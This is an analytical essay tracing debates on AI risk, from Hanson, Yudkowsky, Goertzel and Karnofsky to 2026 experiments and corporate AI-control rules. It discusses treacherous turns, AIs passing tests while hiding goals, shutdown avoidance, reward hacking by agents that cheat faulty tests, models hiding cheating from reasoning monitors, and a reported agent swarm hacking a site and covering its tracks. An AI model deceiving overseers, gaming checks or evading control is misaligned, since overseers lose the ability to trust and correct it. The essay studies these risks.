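In Hanson's more hopeful scenario, many machines would live under law. Economists have models in which entirely selfish agents cooperate, and he thought a world of selfish machines would need only somewhat more policing than ours. He doubted that the machines would uphold a legal system that gave most of their income to a few old humans, but he expected them to uphold limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Even a tiny share of income in such a rich world would keep the humans comfortable.

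Yudkowsky feared that AIs would easily agree "to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems". A human investor cannot watch every investment or see into an adviser's mind, but an AI might be able to monitor all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code.

Hanson's kind of law protects the weak as long as the strong cannot easily make an exception for them. Machines that found it hard to agree on whose property to seize might respect everybody's, including ours. If they could agree on "everyone except humans" and check that the others were keeping to it, people would face a cartel, which might be no easier to resist than a single AI. In 2008 Yudkowsky mostly asserted that many AIs with different goals would reach such an agreement. He had somewhat better grounds by August 2017, when his page *AI safety mindset* was last updated. The page cited formal work on cooperation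 in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other. He thought it increasingly likely that superintelligences could coordinate, which would be an enormous problem for any plan to control AIs by setting them against each other.

In a 2013 post on the economics site Econlib, the writer agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would arrive gradually and in many places. But the writer was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence seriously at all, because the writer considered observation a better way to learn about the world than imagination.

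### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel also wanted more observation, but he was trying to build an advanced AI himself. He led OpenCog, an open-source AI project that the Singularity Institute had helped to fund, and he had held the title of director of research at the institute. When he wrote about his project in 2010, commenters told him that creating an advanced AI without a proof of its safety was essentially killing everyone, and some hoped he would fail.

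Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied to them. The Scary Idea was that anyone who built an advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AI might do so in the worst case. What he could not find was a clear argument that it was likely, so he put one together from things he had read and heard:

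1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, and people could do little to stop it.
4. Unless the AI began with a provably friendly design, the result would very probably have no respect for people's right to exist.

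The first two points are mainly reasons for believing the fourth, so the conclusion depends on the last two. For disaster to be 90% likely, each of those would have to be about 95% likely (0.95 × 0.95 is roughly 0.9). If each were 50% likely, the chance of disaster would be 25%, which is alarming but too low to call "highly likely".

Goertzel thought the first point plausible and the other three doubtful. Human values had changed a great deal over time and seemed to him fairly robust. He thought an explosive improvement was possible but expected gradual progress up to the level of a very intelligent human first. He also pointed out that showing a disaster could happen does not by itself give a reason to expect it, which applies to the whole argument.

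He also did not think the institute's remedy was feasible. A proof about a computer relies on our understanding of physics, which scientists revise from time to time, and nobody knew how to turn "safe" into a mathematical goal. He had sketched a design that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He proposed making early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics by experiment. People could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over other dangerous technologies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can work on almost any kind of problem, as people can.) Meanwhile, he worried more about malicious people getting hold of the early systems.

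Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) had set out the institute's own case that year in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They were more cautious than Goertzel's commenters and did not claim to predict whether an intelligence explosion would go well or badly, but they wrote that a broad range of designs "could cause human extinction". They acknowledged that diminishing returns might slow an AI's self-improvement, but gave two reasons to expect it to be quick. First, if software is the hard part of AI, by the time someone writes it there may be enough hardware to run many fast copies. Second, humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could build a civilisation, since we built one as soon as we could.

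Neither reason gives the probability that Goertzel wanted. But according to the paper, an unsafe AI might "actively mimic safe benevolence" until it became powerful, because people would destroy it if they found out what it was. If so, a robot butler with a bad goal and enough foresight would do well in the experiments Goertzel planned to run first.

Goertzel could fairly answer that an artificial toddler has very little foresight, and his experiments would be informative as long as that remained true. But it would be hard to know when that changed, because a system that had learned to hide its goals would have no reason to reveal its greater foresight.

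Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, as opposed to what it will achieve. Someone inspecting Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not have told that it would win the match, but might have seen that it searched for winning positions. This approach would get around the mimicry because it relies on looking inside the machine instead of watching how it behaves. But people would have to be able to understand the machine's insides, and Goertzel suspected that any intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable.

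### An AI that only gives advice

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he did not recommend giving money to the institute. One of his reasons was that its researchers had neglected a kind of AI that would have no goals to conflict with anybody's, which Karnofsky (2012) called a *tool*, as opposed to an *agent*.

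His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software plans routes far better than the driver does, but it has no reason to trick him into following one.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they are programmed to do after a calculation. Both first calculate which action would do best by some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, as he thought they could in nearly all modern software, they can choose which to build. A tool in his sense has no goals, so nobody needs to confine it, unlike an AI locked in a box, such as Bostrom's fettered superintelligence, which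 has goals that people try to control by force.

He thought that tools were much safer than agents, including Friendly ones. He put the chance that switching on an AI would end in disaster at more than 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and best qualified people had checked the argument that it was Friendly. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He quoted a forum comment by Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong.

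Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and conceded that the institute had never written a clear answer to the point about tools. Yudkowsky answered it later that year. He argued that a tool able to find better plans than any person could would need much the same model of the world and powers of search as an agent, and that the apparently harmless step of displaying the answer conceals most of the difficulty.

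Deep Blue chose each move by searching a tree of billions of positions, which no one could read. People may likewise have no way to check a tool's prediction that some DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. Its builders will therefore ask for explanations that people can understand, and the program must search for explanations that have the right effect on the reader. Yudkowsky gave an example, borrowed from a forum reader, of how this might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the tool's answer is that he will almost certainly die of it soon. He despairs and kills himself, which meets his request because the disease is gone and he has spent nothing.

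A less dramatic example may be more realistic. Plan A would save a company $8 million, but its managers would approve it only half the time because it is hard to follow. Plan B would save $3 million, and they would approve it every time. A tool that scores plans by the money they would save if carried out will recommend A. Suppose its builders want managers to accept more of its advice, so they change the score to the chance of approval. The tool now recommends B, and over time it gets better at finding whatever persuades managers. It still only gives advice, but it now searches for ways to get past the people who are supposed to check that advice.

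Karnofsky could reply that the builders should have left the score alone, and by his definition they were no longer building a tool. That is reasonable, but it means safety depends on the details of the score, not only on whether the program acts or advises.

Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. A computer does not ask permission each time it reallocates memory, and a car's stability control can't wait for the driver to approve each correction. Karnofsky had expected only shortsighted and greedy programmers to release an AI as an agent, and he wanted security measures to stop them. But carmakers did not install stability control out of greed. People leave out human approval whenever the effort or delay seems to outweigh the benefit, and each decision to do so may be sensible on its own.

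### Why a good test result may mean little

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the name *treacherous turn* to the problem of an AI that imitates good behaviour. Goertzel (2015) quotes his definition in a long review also called *Superintelligence*. The AI cooperates while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning, forms a "singleton" (a world order with a single decision-maker at the top) and begins to pursue its real goals. Goertzel remarked that Yudkowsky had already put forward nearly all of the book's main ideas. The idea of a treacherous turn was in the institute's 2010 paper, but Bostrom's definition adds that the AI's behaviour improves beforehand, so developers who saw each version behave better than the last would naturally take it as progress.

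By comparison, if engineers open a reactor valve 1,000 times and it never sticks, they can be 95% confident that it sticks less than about once in 330 attempts. The test can still mislead them, because a valve that works in a cool, dry laboratory may jam in hot steam. But they can repeat the test in steam, and the valve does not work better because they are watching.

In a hypothetical group of 100 AIs, 50 are safe and 50 have harmful goals. Half of the harmful ones are naive and act on their goals whenever they can. The other half understand that they are being tested and have a reason to pass. Each test catches nine in ten of the remaining naive AIs and none of those that understand they are being tested. After three tests, nearly all the naive ones are gone and a third of the remaining AIs are harmful, a share that stays the same after 1,000 more tests.

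Testing has helped here, since the share of harmful AIs has fallen from a half. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reduce it further, because every remaining harmful AI would pass them. The developers need a test that these AIs don't recognise. They could make the test more realistic, as the engineers did with the steam, but the most important situation to test is a real opportunity to take over, and nobody can safely offer that.

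Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, had suggested a partial answer in an exchange with Karnofsky (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). They discussed "tripwires", which would automatically shut an AI down if it behaved in ways its makers did not expect, and which would be hidden from the AI. A tripwire might catch an AI that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is watching. But it works only while it stays secret, and in 2001 Yudkowsky had ruled out methods that depend on an AI believing something false, because he expected them to fail in the long run.

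Goertzel wrote that nobody can rule out the treacherous turn, but that there is no reason to think it especially likely. He had made the same complaint about the Scary Idea. He thought Bostrom's chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" showed only that doom was a plausible outcome. He argued that developers will build an AI, teach it and live with it, rather than draw it at random from the space of possible minds. He suggested experiments with AIs well below human level to find out when treacherous turns happen and whether an AI's relationship with its makers affects them.

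This is a good suggestion, because a treacherous turn requires several things that may not develop together. The AI has to have a goal its makers would object to, realise that they would object, and conceal the goal well. An AI that met the first two conditions but was bad at concealment would give itself away, and its makers would learn something important while it was still weak. The danger is that they might then train the AI until they no longer caught it misbehaving, without being able to tell from its behaviour whether they had removed the bad goal or only improved the concealment. A long series of experiments without any treachery would also be less reassuring about cleverer AIs than about the ones tested.

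### Borrowing the attacker from computer security

By 2017 Yudkowsky was giving designers two pieces of advice that sound contradictory: to examine a design as though an intelligent opponent were attacking it, and to build an AI that is not an opponent.

The first came from computer security, as did Schneier's phrase "security mindset". *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, uses a numerical example to explain why an attacker is different from bad luck. A program that accepts a kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose that 10^100 of them make it misbehave. If the program received a billion random inputs a second, it would almost certainly not misbehave before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands it may find one of the bad inputs in an afternoon.

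The security professional in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* adds that the optimization matters more than the "adversary". Anything that selects strongly for unusual results will find unusual inputs, whether or not it has hostile intentions, so the security advice also applies to AI.

*AI safety mindset* gives the example of AIXI, a mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an agent that acts to maximise a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Yudkowsky commented that nobody could call this a malfunction, since AIXI would be doing exactly what its equations specify. A designer who asked only how the training was supposed to work could easily miss the problem, but would probably find it by asking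 how an ingenious opponent might get the most reward.

He thought this made AI safety more like cryptography than bridge-building. An engineer has to find one design that stands up, while a cryptographer has to find one that withstands every attack, including those he has not thought of. Surviving every attack so far does not prove that a design meets this standard.

Extra complication often makes matters worse. The Enigma machine, which Germany used for secret messages in the Second World War, scrambled each letter with a set of turning wheels. In 1926 its designers added a reflector that sent the letter back through the wheels for a second scrambling. As a result, no letter could stand for itself, which greatly helped codebreakers.

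Good security often comes from having less to defend. The security professional in the dialogue would protect a password file by not storing the passwords. Instead, the computer can keep a "hash" of each one, a scrambled version that is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to turn back into it. When somebody logs in, the computer scrambles what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the file still doesn't have the passwords, so the system no longer depends on the file being too hard for anyone to steal.

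Yudkowsky wanted to do the same with assumptions about AI. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to improve dramatically overnight while its operators slept, he replied that designers should not have to guess. They could make the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount until a programmer had checked it. If that worked, the system would be safe whether the improvement took a year or a millisecond, and the question that he and Hanson had failed to settle would matter much less.

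### The non-adversarial principle

This way of thinking, taken far enough, leads to Yudkowsky's second piece of advice. If safety depends on the assumption that people can outwit an AI, the best improvement is to remove that dependence. He called this the *non-adversarial principle*: developers should design an advanced AI so that it and its operators never come into conflict. The principle turns his 2001 objection to the adversarial attitude into a rule for engineers.

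Under this rule, Yudkowsky wanted designers to ask how to build an AI that wants its off-switch to exist before asking how to keep the AI from destroying the switch. Similarly, if they didn't want an AI to use the internet, he wanted them to first try to build one that would leave the internet alone even if someone connected it.

His reason was that everything an AI does follows from a program that people wrote, even if the program has since rewritten itself. An AI that looks for a way out of its box is running a search that its designers started. If they are counting on that search to find nothing, they are relying on having thought of everything it might try. Even if they succeed, they have used computing power on an attempt to defeat them.

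He still wanted the box, and compared it to the containment shell of a nuclear power station. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts, but they would not plan a meltdown just because they expected the shell to hold. If a boxed AI ever tried to escape, he thought its designers should be astonished and should look for the assumption that had failed.

The comparison describes priorities well, but a containment shell is a better fallback than a box. Whatever causes a meltdown doesn't make the molten fuel more likely to find a crack in the shell. If designers fail to give an AI goals that keep it in its box, they may have built one that looks for ways out, so the box faces its hardest test just when they need it. A box is more useful for weaker systems and as an alarm, because a clumsy escape attempt shows the AI's makers, with little harm done, that they were wrong about its goals.

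Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to satisfy the principle. The obstacle is the kind of instrumental goal that Omohundro had described, and it arises even in a robot that fetches coffee. The robot considers many plans, predicts the result of each and picks the one most likely to put coffee on the desk. Simply walking to the kitchen succeeds 95% of the time, because there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. Disabling the switch first raises the success rate to 99%. Nobody programmed the robot to look for ways to avoid being switched off, but a general search for ways to fetch coffee includes them.

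The builders of a coffee-making robot might forbid it to touch its off switch. Its next best plan could be to lock the room containing the switch or, if they forbid that too, to send the operator on an errand. Yudkowsky called this the problem of the *nearest unblocked strategy*, in which each prohibition moves the search to the closest plan it does not cover. A ban on anything that affects the chance of being switched off would cover all these plans, but it would also rule out making good coffee, because a satisfied operator is less likely to reach for the switch. The builders could instead count being switched off as a success, but the robot might then press the switch itself because that takes less effort than making coffee.

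A narrower search would avoid all this, but it would also miss useful plans. A machine that considers only routes to the kitchen will never consider the switch, or borrowing a cup when the cupboard is empty. People want a general AI because it finds plans they did not list in advance. Yudkowsky saw a major open problem in letting it search for those plans without also searching for ways to get around its operators.

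## 2018 to 2026: the claim compared with the behaviour of AI systems

The coffee robot was imaginary, but researchers had already watched real programs find plans nobody had given them. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a program collecting points would also race. Instead it found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

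Training tried many ways of steering the boat and strengthened those that scored well, much as a drug leaves resistant bacteria to multiply. The program had no model of what its makers wanted and didn't need one to score well. The boat example was therefore enough to confirm the modest version of the early argument, that a blind search can find a gap its designers missed.

The stronger version requires a system with some model of the safeguard. Evidence about this came mostly from language models, which companies train on large amounts of text and then improve with rewards. An agent is a language model running in software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. It can read the rules it works under and sometimes the program that scores it.

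*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, discusses an experiment in which language models played chess against the Stockfish engine. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. The paper accepts that o3 was hacking the game, but objects that the experimenters also counted unexpected moves as hacks because a model might be trying to confuse its opponent. An unexpected move may just be a bad one. In other tests, models have sometimes resisted shutdown or oversight.

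### One accepted cheat

*Reward hacking* is when a system earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in how people grade its work. In November 2026, Vaid of Harvard Business School reported 17 experiments on reward hacking, involving six frontier models and about 20,000 agents, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid had recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

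Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it, but one of the tests was wrong. If a test expects 7 where the right answer is 6, correct code fails. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the answer it expected. The instructions forbade this and told any agent that could not complete the task as specified to write "ABORT" and explain why instead.

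Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated, against 4% of those that saw only honest work.

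The example of cheating may not explain all of the rise from 7% to 94%, because the teams' instructions also had an added sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid showed lone agents that sentence and no example, 30 of 68 cheated. The teams had also produced their own files, so the agents that saw a cheat may have been working on problems where cheating was easier. A later experiment measures the effect of an example better, because Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the file.

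| Model | Cheating with no accepted cheat in the file | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One example still doubled the rate in the first model and raised it more than ninefold in the second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

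This is a common-cause failure, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that several agents will keep each other honest. Suppose each agent in a team of four independently has a 33% chance of cheating in the first round. All four would cheat only about 1.2% of the time, but at least one would cheat about 80% of the time. If each of the other three then has a 94% chance of cheating in the next round, all three will do so about 83% of the time.

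Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always labelled as rejected, cheated themselves. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early enough. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% if the file had already marked the cheat as accepted.

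Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

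Cheating carried over within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39% of cases if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. The models did not change, so whatever made the first agent more likely to cheat was mostly in the conversation and disappeared with it. Bostrom's paperclip machine, by contrast, would have deliberately passed on its goal.

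### Why the agents cheated

These agents read the rule and found a way around it, which makes them adaptive adversaries in a weak sense. But the early writers feared systems that would keep looking for new ways around their safeguards because a goal required it. The cheating is good evidence for that only if a goal caused it, and there are at least three other possible explanations.

The agents may have misunderstood what people wanted. They were told not to cheat, but also that code passing the tests is accepted, and a conscientious new employee might conclude that the boss cared mainly about passing the tests. Vaid tested something close to this by acknowledging in a note in the file that the test was faulty. When the agents could also see a cheat that had been accepted, the note cut cheating from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Confusion seems to explain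 a good part of gpt-4.1's cheating and much less of gpt-5.6-luna's.

The agents may have been imitating what they saw. A language model learns to continue text in keeping with what came before, so a file full of cheats makes another cheat more likely. This would explain why most agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected. It doesn't explain an experiment in which agents saw six honest teammates whose correct code had failed. These agents had no cheat to copy. They had learned only that honest work would not pass, which matters to a system that is trying to pass, and 14% of them cheated. None of the agents cheated in teams of the same size that saw an empty file.

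The models may be acting out of a habit formed in training. If developers reward a coding model whenever its code passes the tests, a trick that passes gets the same reward as a proper solution. The model may then use tricks whenever it sees a failing test, without working out what a pass would achieve. Differences in training might also explain why some models behave differently from others, although the differences in behaviour may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

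The agents may instead have been pursuing a goal, in the sense that they predicted what would get their code accepted and did that. This explanation overlaps with habit, since rewarding agents for passing could produce either a fixed trick or a general search for anything that passes. The difference matters for safety because a developer can train away a fixed trick, but an agent that has learned to search will look for another one.

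In Yudkowsky's example of a drive to the airport, the driver would get round any closed road. The example suggests a way to tell whether an agent that cheats on a coding test has only one trick or is pursuing a pass. For example, the agent might write code that recognises the test's input. If experimenters made that impossible, an agent with only that trick would stop cheating, but one pursuing a pass might edit the test file or try to persuade the reviewer to approve its code.

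Other changes would help distinguish between the remaining explanations. Experimenters could fill the file with violations that don't help anybody pass. A model that imitates what it reads should copy them, while one that is trying to pass should ignore them. To test for habit, experimenters could train two copies of a model, one on sound tests and one on faulty tests that reward cheating, and compare them on new kinds of work. Testing for foresight would require a harder task, in which cheating helps only after several steps that gain nothing by themselves. None of the experiments that Vaid reports does this.

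Training can also produce concealment that no part of the model had to plan. Vaid describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading the reasoning a model wrote before acting. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, models under strong pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it, because the training favoured cheats that the monitor missed. Such a model might look from outside as if it were scheming deliberately.

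The same uncertainty applies to incidents outside the laboratory. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* puts their number at roughly 700, while Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* puts it at over a thousand. Reuters also reports that the agents sometimes tried to cover their tracks.

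This incident is much stronger evidence of what agents can do than a faulty programming test is, because the target was a real company's defences. It is less clear evidence of why they acted as they did, since an agent might delete the logs because it foresaw an investigation or because it had learned from many accounts of hacking that intruders do so.

### What the chimpanzees were doing

Summerfield and colleagues thought researchers had too often skipped such alternatives. They reviewed studies of AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want, and compared them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

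A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". People were enchanted, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild relatives, recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

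Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the AI studies: a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and exaggerated descriptions. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. In another study, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects after the researchers told them to. This shows that models can underperform on purpose, but they were following instructions, so the result gives little cause for alarm.

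They proposed a control for experiments that give a model two conflicting aims. Researchers would tell the model to recommend one dessert, then let it learn that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts just as it wavers in a story about sabotage, the sinister result may come more from the story than from the model. They also compared a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells us little about how the actor behaves at home.

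The team experiments meet many of these demands. Vaid showed agents the same cheat, changing only its label, then reported rates and compared them with what agents did alone. The controls showed that the example did not cause all of the rise to 94%.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised studies agreed that studies estimating how often a model misbehaves need controls, but thought controls mattered less in red teaming, which aims to refute a general claim, such as that a model always follows its developer's rules. One genuine counterexample is enough for that. This is correct, but a counterexample, like Yudkowsky's role-plays of 2002, cannot be used to estimate how often models will misbehave.

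The same researcher rejected the advice to avoid words such as "wants" and "believes". If a model plays characters, those words describe the characters well. Users mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant, so knowing how that character tends to behave is useful, whatever one thinks about the mechanism that produces it.

The actor comparison also has a more practical weakness, because an agent playing a gangster, unlike an actor with a fake gun, may have real means of doing harm, such as a company's passwords. Summerfield and colleagues answered a related objection by noting that a fully compliant model is less dangerous than one with its own harmful aims, because people can tell it what to do. That is reassuring as long as only the operator gives instructions, but Vaid's agents took their lead partly from other agents.

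(The comparison with apes breaks down in another place, as Summerfield and colleagues concede: a chimpanzee's abilities stay much the same from year to year.)

Some people in the field share their doubts. In *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue between researchers, one speaker complains that others work hard on "avoiding schemers" as though they had strong reasons to expect any. But the speaker is criticising the idea of scheming within a single pass through the network, the calculation that produces the next fragment of text. The speaker accepts that agency may well come from "scaffolded" systems, in which ordinary software calls a model repeatedly and gives it tools. The agents that cheated in Vaid's teams and attacked Hugging Face were scaffolded systems, so the criticism doesn't apply to them.

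### Reactors and hackers in a 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the early argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare superintelligence to a nuclear reactor and to an insecure computer, each for a different purpose.

The reactor represents a self-reinforcing process that can move faster than its operators can respond and leaves them little margin for error. The example given is Chernobyl, where the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button and made matters worse, because the control rods' graphite tips briefly increased the reaction as they went in. As in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, the reactor does not stand for an opponent.

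Yudkowsky and Soares take the idea of an opponent from computer security, as Yudkowsky did in his advice of 2017. In their comparison, the AI's own search for ways to succeed takes the attacker's place and pushes against whatever rules its makers have given it. They also compare AI with space probes, which engineers usually can't repair after launch, because they think the first AI able to kill everybody would leave no chance to correct a mistake.

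The cheating agents provide evidence mainly about the security comparison. A test suite that worked for honest programmers failed against agents that found the one wrong answer it would accept. The reactor comparison concerns an AI that improves itself faster than people can respond. The team experiments provide no evidence about this because the models in them stayed fixed.

Anyone who counts such cheating as an early sign of what Yudkowsky and Soares predict ought to count good behaviour too. If the 94% is evidence about future systems, so are Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest reports. A believer in the treacherous turn can reply that a system with hidden goals would also behave well in tests. That is true, and it makes good behaviour weaker evidence, but still evidence to anyone who wasn't already sure that the goals were bad.

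The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had published the best-known statement of the opposing view, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, five months before the book. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore responds to the general picture of superintelligence rather than the book's particular arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is what it is in a position to change. They argue that people decide how much power to give a system, and they expect companies to withhold important decisions from it until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They treat deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can inspect a model's insides and use other AI systems to help.

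This answers the wolves and chess players of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter better than it answers his point about tests. The builders do start with most of the advantages, and Vaid's experiments show that ordinary research can expose a problem, measure it and find partial remedies. But they also show that a good record in minor work can mislead without any deceit. A company that tried gpt-4.1 in a team with no accepted cheats in its file would have seen little cheating and had no warning of what a single accepted cheat could do.

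The argument also depends on companies waiting for proof that their agents are reliable. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that at least one leading developer gave its agents enough access to do serious harm before it could rely on them.

### The model as an employee

On 10 October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published an essay, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists its seven principles, which include limiting what a model can reach, having a different model or mechanism check important recommendations, and keeping records that the model can't alter. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that he wanted companies to assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start, and that he wanted an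 authorised person always to be able to stop it mid-task.

In security, an insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee with a key. Financial Express quotes Nadella as putting models in this category "not because they are necessarily malicious". Any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control.

A clerk who pays the wrong account by mistake is much like a faulty valve, and a bank can estimate how often such mistakes will happen. If a fraudster tricks the clerk into paying, the fraudster is the adaptive adversary. Likewise, when an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in a document, the adversary is the outsider who hid them. Only a clerk who is stealing for himself resembles the AI that Omohundro described. Nadella did not need to decide whether such AIs exist.

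Some precautions work whether an agent's behaviour comes from a habit or a goal, so they are sensible when nobody can yet tell which it is. An agent that can move at most $10,000 a day can't lose more than that in a day, whether it errs, obeys a fraudster or has plans of its own, provided that it can't raise the limit. The cap gives a company an upper limit on its losses, just as the known quantity of radioactive material gave Rasmussen's team an upper limit on what a reactor could release. An emergency brake is less dependable. It works well on an agent that is making a visible mistake, but an agent that plans might try to keep the operator from using it, as Good's machine of 1970 illustrated.

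The comparison with employees can mislead, however, because a company may run many copies of the same model. Suppose 1% of people would steal from their employer. A firm with 1,000 employees can expect about ten thieves, and if it requires two randomly chosen employees to sign each payment, both signers will be thieves for about one payment in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a harmful goal that would lead it to steal, and the firm runs 1,000 copies of it. The expected number of thieves is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a thousand. Requiring a second copy to sign each payment therefore gives almost no extra protection, because if one copy is a thief, the other is too.

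Nadella's advice to use different models for checking is a partial answer, although models trained in similar ways may also share faults. Failures can also occur after checking. Vaid's AI reviewer was the same model as the agents it checked and still caught nearly every cheat, but other agents then read the rejected cheats in the shared file, and the cheats spread. Vaid suggests testing whether removing them from the file would prevent this.

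Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) warned that some AI agents might turn against the companies using them, but also predicted success for organisations that treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2026, lists loss of control as a danger alongside weapons and cyberattacks. It defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control "through adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", so the company's risk assessment now includes something close to an adaptive adversary among its ordinary entries.

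### Failing the task

In September 2026, a few weeks before Nadella's essay, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds. The code requires these models to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). It ranks above the policies of the business running a model, which rank above users' instructions. Neither the business nor users can override the rules on human control.

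*Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, from Digital Trends, describes another rule, under which the model should fail a task rather than break the code to complete it.

This rule is about what the model aims for, so it is closer to Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle than to containment. Nadella's essay deals with containment instead because it addresses companies that use AI, often AI made by someone else. These companies can restrict a model's access but usually can't change what its makers trained it to do, so containment, which Yudkowsky treated as a backstop, may be the only safeguard available to them.

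Vaid's agents already had almost the same rule in their instructions. Most of the agents that saw an accepted cheat still broke the rule, but Claude Opus 5.5 followed it every time. A written rule therefore protects people only as far as the model has learned to follow it. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on its code. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company planned to use a revised version from 2027.

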